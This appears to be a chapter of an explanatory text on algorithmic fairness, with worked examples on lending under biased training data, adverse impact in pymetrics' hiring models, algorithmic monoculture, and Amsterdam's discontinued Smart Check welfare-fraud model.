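In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) work out when a fairer lending policy becomes cheaper because its decisions change applicants' scores. They compare policies that weigh the lender's losses and fairness differently, each a reasonable compromise on the data available beforehand. They then let the decisions change the scores and measure the losses and fairness again.

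The Rawlsian version of fairness in their paper reduces the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers either group's approval rate. Under this version, a policy that puts too little weight on fairness is worse than a fairer one on both counts, provided that disadvantaged borrowers at the break-even point end up costing the lender less if they are approved than if they are refused. An egalitarian version equalises the two groups' burdens, and may do so by refusing more of the advantaged group. For the same result to hold, the lender must then also gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged group.

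Simulations with credit score data supported the result when the lender counted only the profits and losses on loans it made. If the lender instead counts every wrong prediction, its errors can fall as applicants' prospects worsen, because someone almost certain to default is easy to classify. A lender's improving accuracy is therefore poor evidence that borrowers are doing well.

The argument also depends on the borrower returning to the same lender. In practice, a customer with a better score can borrow from a rival, who then profits from the risk the first lender took. Each lender would therefore have less reason to take that risk than lenders as a whole, as with employers who explore.

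### When the records are wrong

So far the lender has known each borrower's true chance of repaying. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2023) considers lenders whose training data are biased. In its main case, earlier decision-makers recorded some creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group as bad risks. If they recorded only a share β of the creditworthy members correctly, a model trained on those records learns a repayment probability of β*p* instead of the true probability *p*.

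A modest error can exclude an entire group from credit. If a lender requires a 0.8 chance of repayment but its data scales a group's true chances down by a factor of β, it will approve only members whose true chance is at least 0.8/β. At β = 0.9 the real requirement rises to 0.89, and once β falls below 0.8 nobody in the group can meet it. Liao and Naghizadeh found the same effect in an experiment on credit score data, where they treated the repayment rates as true and then marked down those of Black borrowers. Without a fairness constraint, the lender stopped lending to the Black group altogether at fairly low levels of error, but every constraint they tried prevented this.

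As the table shows, only some of the constraints generally still hold when a rule fitted to satisfy them on biased data is applied to people's true scores and outcomes.

| Error in the training data | Equal approval rates | Equal opportunity | Equal approval of people who would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers in the disadvantaged group recorded as bad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bad borrowers in the advantaged group recorded as good | Yes | No | Yes |
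| Scores of good borrowers in the disadvantaged group understated | No | No | Yes |

A constraint still holds if the error doesn't change the numbers that the constraint uses. Equal approval rates don't use repayment labels, so wrong labels don't affect them. When good borrowers are recorded as bad at random, those still recorded as good are typical of good borrowers, so equal opportunity holds. But the recorded defaulters now include many people who would have repaid, so a rule based on them goes wrong. Equalized odds uses both recorded repayers and recorded defaulters, and it generally fails under either kind of labelling error. The last row assumes that the lender later sees correct scores. If the scores stayed understated in the same way, equal approval rates and equal opportunity would still hold.

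A lender can satisfy the constraint and still make too few loans. When good borrowers in the disadvantaged group are recorded as bad, the lender underestimates how profitable that group is, and because the constraint ties the groups together, it raises the cut-off for both. Its profits fall under both equal approval rates and equal opportunity, usually more under equal approval rates when few people in the disadvantaged group are creditworthy.

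A constraint can nonetheless lead the lender back to the accurate rule. According to Liao and Naghizadeh, Blum and Stangl's 2020 paper *Recovering from Biased Data* shows that requiring equal opportunity can make a model trained on biased data more accurate.

Groups A and B are the same size. In each group, 50 of every 100 members have good files and repay with probability 0.9, and the other 50 have poor files and repay with probability 0.5. The lender needs a repayment probability of at least 0.8, so its best rule is to approve members with good files in both groups, for a profit of 25 per 100 members of each group. But the records wrongly show a fifth of the B borrowers who repaid as having defaulted, so B members with good files appear to repay with probability 0.72, and the lender refuses them all.

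Approving the good files in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, because they include 45 of A's 70 recorded repayers and 36 of B's 56, or 64 percent in each case. Based on its own records, the lender expects to gain 25 on A and lose 20 on B, for a net gain of 5, which is better than lending to nobody. It therefore approves the right people and actually earns 50, twice what it would have earned without the constraint.

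The constraint stops working if the records misdescribe too many of B's good borrowers. If they misdescribe a quarter, the lender expects to lose 31 on B, more than it gains on A, and the cheapest way to comply is to stop lending to both groups. If A is four times as large as B, the constraint works until the records misdescribe more than 55 percent of B's good borrowers. A large majority group therefore makes the constraint better at repairing an error, whereas in the example based on Liu and colleagues' model it made the constraint more harmful. In both cases, profits from A make it worthwhile for the lender to raise B's approval rate towards A's, which is right when the groups are alike but damaging when they are not.

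Experiments that added artificial errors to real data also showed that repair is possible. Liao and Naghizadeh changed the labels of qualified women in the Adult dataset, a standard income benchmark, and of qualified people under 30 in a German credit dataset. Models trained with a fairness constraint were sometimes more accurate on the true labels than the model trained without one. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraint stops the model from fitting the biased labels too closely.

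### Who the extra borrowers are

A lender cannot tell from its records alone whether a constraint would correct an error or cause harm, because a recorded repayment rate of 0.72 looks the same whether it is accurate or should be 0.9. The effect depends on how often the borrowers who get loans only because of the constraint actually repay. With the profits and score changes used above, there are three possibilities.

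| True repayment chance of the extra borrowers | Lender | Borrowers' scores, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Gains | Rise |
| Between two-thirds and 0.8 | Loses | Rise |
| Below two-thirds | Loses | Fall |

If B's applicants with good files truly repay at a rate above 0.8, the constraint corrects a mistake, and total welfare rises unless the lender meets it by refusing good borrowers in the other group. If the rate is below two-thirds, the constraint lowers welfare unless access to credit has a value that the score doesn't measure. Between those rates, it transfers money from the lender to the borrowers, which may be worthwhile if society gives the borrowers' gains more weight. At a rate of 0.72, for example, each loan would cost the lender 0.4 and raise the borrower's score by 12 points.

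A lender could find out by making random test loans like those in the previous section. Lenders can record payments more accurately than interviewers can judge candidates, so outright mislabelling is probably a smaller problem in lending than in hiring, at least for people who receive a loan. Mislabelling becomes serious if the lender counts refused applicants as bad risks, as some police models count unsearched people as innocent. Separate cut-offs for each racial group would also face legal challenges in the United States.

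When a lender approves too few of a group's applicants because their credit files are thin, requiring more approvals does not supply the missing information. In the earlier example with a 60 percent score, forcing the lender to approve the group's upper half would reach 30 strong applicants and 20 weak ones. The lender would lose 5. On average, the strong borrowers' credit scores would rise by 52.5 points and the weak borrowers' would fall by 15. A precise score would let the lender approve all 50 strong applicants, earn 25, and avoid giving the weak applicants loans they would probably regret.

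## A hiring vendor that tried to remove bias from every model

Outsiders rarely see how a fairness constraint performs on real job applicants. Pymetrics, which built screening models for large employers, tested each model for group disparities before delivery and later gave its records to independent researchers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings.

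Across all positions combined, the models recommended Black and white applicants at similar rates. But in about a tenth of the positions the researchers could test, the models recommended Black applicants so much less often than the most recommended group that American guidelines would treat the gap as evidence of discrimination.

### Learning from current employees

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. Pymetrics stored the results and reused them if the person applied for another position within 330 days.

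To build a model for a client, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role. It used these as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model learned to tell the two apart and gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. It recommended those above 0.5, who made up 58.2 percent of applicants on average.

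The employer chose which employees to use, and *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes them as the top performers in each role. But only someone the firm had already hired could be a top performer, and the random profiles did not come from people who had done the job badly. The label therefore combines performance with past hiring. A capable person whom the firm never hired can appear only among the negative examples, much as the police models count everyone who wasn't searched as innocent.

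Suppose 60 percent of white people and 40 percent of Black people play a certain game fast, and speed has nothing to do with the job. A firm has hired nine white people for every Black person, without regard to speed. Among its employees, 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 percent play fast. If the random profiles are half white and half Black, 50 percent of them belong to fast players. A model trained on equal numbers of employees and random profiles gives fast players a score of 0.58/(0.58 + 0.50) = 0.54 and slow players 0.42/(0.42 + 0.50) = 0.46. It therefore recommends all the fast players and none of the slow ones, or 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants.

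If the firm had hired equal numbers from each group, speed would not have distinguished its employees from the random profiles. The model reproduces the imbalance in past hiring even though race is not one of its inputs. With only 50 employees, a difference of 8 percentage points could also arise by chance, so a small training group can produce disparities that prejudice did not cause.

### The vendor's test

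Pymetrics designed its games so that scores would not correlate with membership in protected groups. It also compared scores by age, gender and ethnicity, and publicly released its testing software, audit-AI. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a 2020 audit by Wilson and colleagues, who worked with pymetrics' staff to check whether the company tested its models properly. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics funded the audit, which found that the seven models it examined had been trained under a constraint against adverse impact.

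A selection procedure has adverse impact when it passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The usual measure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). In the example of the fast players, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so the model fails. With rates of 48 and 60 percent, it would just pass.

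The four-fifths rule is therefore a loose version of the equal selection rates discussed earlier, and it has the same limits. The health score based on spending, for example, would have shown no adverse impact on Black patients.

The guidelines allow for chance when numbers are small. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Their test statistic is

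z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ is the highest group's selection rate, s₂ is the other group's rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 22 of 50 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.04. With half as many applicants in each group and the same rates, z is only 1.44, and the position passes.

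An employer that fails the rule has not necessarily broken the law, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists for equating the two. An employer can defend a procedure by showing that it is valid, for example because scores correlate with sales figures. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) nevertheless finds that the rule strongly influences what vendors do.

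In July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. The rescission is projected to become final in November and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has since gone to the White House for review. If the guidelines are rescinded, employers would still face disparate impact lawsuits under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, but they would lose an official method for defending their tests.

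### Passing overall and failing by position

An earlier study by pymetrics' own researchers combined all applications and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues confirmed this, finding pooled rates of 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

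| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Among hundreds of tests, some will reach 1.96 by chance even if no model treats the groups differently. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter threshold for each position, so that on average no more than about 5 percent of the significant results are false positives. It also misses some real disparities, especially at positions with few applicants. The corrected figure of 10.6 percent is the safer estimate, but an enforcement agency investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test.

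Pooling positions hides disparities because a gap at one position can offset an opposite gap at another. Suppose two positions each have 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The first position's model recommends 60 white and 40 Black applicants, and the second's recommends 60 and 66. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.67 at the first position, but the pooled rates are 53 and 60 percent, a ratio of 0.88.

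Pooling applicants across positions can also hide a gap that exists at every position. Suppose the model for one position recommends 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, while the model for a more selective position recommends 40 and 30 percent. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75 at both. If white applicants divide evenly between the positions but 90 percent of Black applicants apply to the less selective one, the pooled rates are 60 and 57 percent, a ratio of 0.95.

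Grouping the real positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions failed after correction.

This matters for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge that data. A vendor with disparities like those at pymetrics could pass an audit done this way.

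The failing positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 26 percent of all applications from Black people, and 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If the models at these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women at 1.75 percent of positions and men at 0.1 percent.

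Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot explain why the company's precautions failed at these positions. One likely reason is that a vendor has to test a model before anyone applies for the job, and the applicants may differ from the test group. If a model recommends 60 percent of white people and 50 percent of Black people in the test group, it passes with a ratio of 0.83. If it later recommends 45 percent of Black applicants and still 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio falls to 0.75. A vendor could guard against this by requiring a higher ratio before delivery and repeating the test on actual applicants.

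About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because the totals miss affected applicants and exclude positions with too little data. But the missing data could bias the ratios in either direction if people who state their race play the games differently from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city. The 10.6 percent figure therefore measures disparity by an American standard, and some of the positions may not fall under American law.

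The data also don't show whom the employers hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. This is plausible, but the guidelines usually call for assessing the whole selection process for a job, and later interviews could narrow or widen the gap. Recommending another applicant would not have created another job, since everyone recommended competes for the same vacancies.

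### Rejected by every model

Most people applied through pymetrics only once, but more than 500,000 applied at least twice. Among those who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 percent from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4 percent from all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4 percent is about 20 people.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would happen if the decisions were independent. If position *j* recommends a share s(j) of its applicants, the chance that *k* positions all reject a person is

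(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If every position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data, and rejections were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The researchers calculated the expected share using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, more people than expected received no recommendation.

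The system's design made some decisions overlap. Each person's game results stayed fixed for months, so models that weighted them similarly produced similar decisions. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant would get the same score at each. The researchers found 42 shared models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

But employers who share nothing can also reject the same people if some applicants are better suited to the work. Suppose four employers screen applicants separately, and half of the applicants have a 0.8 chance of passing each screen while the other half have a 0.4 chance. The average chance of failing a screen is 0.4, so the formula gives 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, as the share of applicants who fail all four. The true share is 6.6 percent, the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.6⁴.

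Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by comparing their data with a large experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. But the economists designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had no differences in quality to agree about, and their decisions should look independent. The experiment therefore cannot show how often separate recruiters would all reject the same real person.

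Pymetrics' records do not include job performance, so they cannot show whether the people its models repeatedly rejected would have done the work well, or even how many of the people the models recommended were good workers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. The finding of adverse impact does not depend on performance data, since a gap in selection rates is enough to begin an investigation.

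### Applying everywhere

The models always give the same score to the same game results, so pymetrics could calculate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. It ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers gave each person a more realistic set of options. The set was the models that had assessed that person, plus any model that had assessed someone else who faced one of those models. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set. Applicants had to face 25 models before the chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. With 939 people, 0.1 percent is less than one person, so 25 is approximate.

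A recommendation only gets an applicant into the group that a recruiter might consider. Twenty-five applications would therefore make it very likely that someone at one of the firms looks at the applicant, but that is still far from a job offer. The people who have to send these extra applications may already be out of work, and long unemployment can damage their health, savings and later chances of an interview.

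### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It can harm applicants whom the algorithm underrates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers do not necessarily hire better workers under monoculture, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own judgement.

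In the model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, and the second hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

Suppose there are two good candidates and one poor one. A firm's own ranking puts the poor candidate first 20 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 40 percent. The algorithm never puts the poor candidate first, and puts them second 58 percent of the time and last 42 percent. Neither method favors one good candidate over the other. The algorithm is clearly better for a single employer.

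If both firms use the algorithm, the first always hires a good candidate, but the second gets the next person on the same list, who is the poor candidate 58 percent of the time. If both use their own judgement, the first hires the poor candidate 20 percent of the time. When the first hires a good one, the second compares the remaining two afresh and chooses the poor one 40 percent of the time, so its overall chance of a poor hire is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. The table shows each firm's average chance of a poor hire before it knows whether it will go first.

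| This firm uses | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 26% | 30% |
| The algorithm | 11.6% | 29% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 29 percent chance of a poor hire instead of 26 percent. Over 100 rounds, they together make 142 good hires instead of 148, a loss of about 4 percent. This loss occurs without any conspiracy or change in the economy.

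The loss depends on how much better the algorithm is. If it put the poor candidate second less than 52 percent of the time, the firms would make more good hires with it than without it. Above 60 percent, a firm whose rival used it would go back to its own judgement. Between those figures, each firm would want the algorithm, but its accuracy would not make up for the lost second opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, but not in the Plackett–Luce model, where sharing a ranking has no effect and the firms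 should therefore use the most accurate one.

The known losses are mostly small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare fell by about 4 percent in one case the researchers found. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The researchers can also construct cases in which total value turns negative, because a firm can lose more on a bad hire than the hire produces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

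These calculations cannot measure the loss at pymetrics, because its models mostly differed between employers and recommended more than half of applicants, leaving employers to choose among those who passed. Kleinberg and Raghavan's measure of welfare also counts only the value of the people hired. In their model two candidates always get jobs, so total welfare is no lower if the same person loses every time than if different people take turns losing. The difference matters a great deal to applicants, because a first offer can end someone's unemployment, while a fifth adds little to the choices of someone who already has four.

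## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Pymetrics tested its models before delivery, and some still failed on the people who later applied. The same thing happened to Smart Check, a model the city of Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. But Amsterdam tested its model again on live applications and then stopped using it.

Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, examined the project. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists therefore wrote tests, which officials ran on the real data before sending back totals.

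The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The authorities had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

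### What the model learned from

A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening and flag fewer people, with errors confirmed in a larger share of the flagged cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

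The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, with each case labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The labels could therefore have been biased. The records also left out everyone whom caseworkers had chosen not to investigate, and this kind of gap can hide errors, as it did in the bail data.

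The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The model flagged anyone scoring above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision.

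### Choosing a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's first model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
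| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged more of them. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch.

The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would face needless investigations at the same rate. This measure has the practical advantage of requiring outcomes only for the people the model flags.

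However, it does not protect innocent people in each group equally. The figures in the table imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would flag 28 percent of the Dutch and 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. The gap between 47 and 60 percent may come partly from biased labels.

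### Reweighting the records

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

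The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports judged the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to Western people whose cases had been investigation-worthy and to non-Western people whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows the effect.

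| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Suppose 60 of the non-Western people and 20 of the Western people have several addresses on file, and that having several addresses is unrelated to errors within each group. In the original records, 55 percent of people with several addresses had cases worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the others. A model that used only this input and flagged anyone with a score above 0.5 would wrongly flag 24 non-Western people and 12 Western people. In the weighted records, the rate is 50 percent for both those with several addresses and those without. The address count therefore stops affecting the score, and the model has to rely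 on inputs that separate good applications from bad ones within both groups.

The weights correct the records if prejudiced investigators produced the difference between 40 and 60, but they hide the difference if it was real. Nobody could tell from the city's data which was true.

On the test data, reweighting almost equalized the share of wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. The city did not try to correct the other differences, and men were still at a disadvantage. After reweighting, nationalities differed more in how often a flag was mistaken. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew.

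A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when groups have different true rates of error.

Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

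### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to an investigation.

| Screener | More wrongful flags by nationality | More wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

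The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, although the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve one as those flagged by caseworkers. If so, more people must have been investigated needlessly.

The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), which uses the model's Dutch name, describes the project and its citizen panel. According to the site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict if the city meant a lower number of mistaken flags, but not if it meant a slightly lower proportion, which was one of the pilot's goals.

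The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. The trust game had the opposite problem, because its training data made cooperation look too rare. If 7 percent of applications truly deserved investigation, and the past cases were otherwise typical, Bayes' rule would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9 percent. The past cases were not typical, so this is only a rough guide, but it supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the cut-off was too low. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but it would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

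In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city council backed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the bias changed direction

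Chance could explain some of the gap between women and men. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 49 women wrongly flagged and 40 men. The test used for pymetrics gives a z of 1.0, so chance could easily produce that difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, the counts would be 195 women and 160 men, and z would be 2.1. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large.

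The pilot's applicants may also have differed from the earlier ones, which is likely a problem at pymetrics too. Suppose the reweighted model flags people whose assets are close to the legal limit, and half of those flags are mistaken. If 20 percent of Dutch applicants and 20 percent of the others are close to the limit, the model wrongly flags 10 percent of each group. If the share among Dutch applicants is 30 percent the next season and the share among the others is still 20 percent, the model wrongly flags 15 percent of Dutch applicants and 10 percent of the others.

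Reweighting may have overcorrected by making the model flag people with whatever traits distinguished Western people who had errors in their applications. Running the first model on the pilot applications would help test this. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the weights would not be the cause. But the test would be incomplete, because investigators did not routinely examine people whom only the first model would have flagged.

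The investigators may also have influenced the results. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator finds nothing, so if investigators cleared women and Dutch people more readily, those groups would seem to suffer more wrongful flags under any screener. That would fit the results for both the caseworkers and the pilot. It fits the first test poorly, because investigators judged those flags too and the pattern was the opposite. For the explanation to hold, investigators would have to have judged differently in the first test, when their findings had no consequences.

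The available data cannot settle the matter. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test records. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the substance was the same. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show whether Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was right to warn that a model balanced by nationality might still treat migrant women unfairly.

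### Rotterdam's earlier model

Amsterdam had taken more care than Rotterdam, whose welfare-fraud model came from the consulting firm Accenture. Rotterdam took over the model's development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review, according to the Pulitzer Center. The model's inputs included how well a person spoke Dutch, but not nationality. In answers to the Dutch lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that language skill could indirectly indicate a person's origin. Journalists who reconstructed the model found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

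Amsterdam avoided the obvious proxies and its first model was still biased against migrants. It found this out because it measured the results.

### Whether the city should have built it

Officials tested the model, published their methods, and stopped before it could affect many more people, so one view is that the process worked. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had liked the project because the city was prepared to find that the idea failed. But the model had passed earlier tests, then did badly when used on real applicants, who bore the consequences.

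The city had also set a standard that such a small pilot could hardly meet. If a model wrongly flags about 10 percent of applicants, measuring the difference between men and women to within one percentage point requires about 14,000 applications, almost nine times as many as the pilot had. The extra year would have brought the total to perhaps half the number required.

The Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their representatives, had told the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. It objected to inputs such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other inputs, but this did not address the objection about personal data, which would apply even to a model with no group bias. The model was also meant to flag honest mistakes,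 which the 3 percent figure excludes, but most applicants whose data it processed would still have done nothing wrong.

De Zwart also advised the city to stop, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Those people would stand to gain from being identified, and someone identified by mistake might only receive an unnecessary letter, whereas a mistaken fraud flag could lead to a visit from an investigator.

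Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. Only weeks before the pilot ended, the city executive had accepted in its reply to the city's auditors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's. The executive did not require the same certainty of caseworkers as it did of Smart Check.

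In 2024 the city planned a pilot to examine them. It would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, according to a letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. Random checks would show how often each group's cases contain errors, which neither the caseworkers' records nor Smart Check's could show. They would also subject some people to a check without any suspicion against them. By June 2025 the city had several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

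The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, told the journalists in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The wider Dutch debate continued in 2026, when Eindhoven University of Technology's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* defined protected characteristics as those on which nobody may base a distinction without objective justification. Equal rates of wrongful flags are not such a justification. Hilde Weerts said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because one can establish it only after it has happened. Weerts suggested that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

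## Language models as screeners of job applicants

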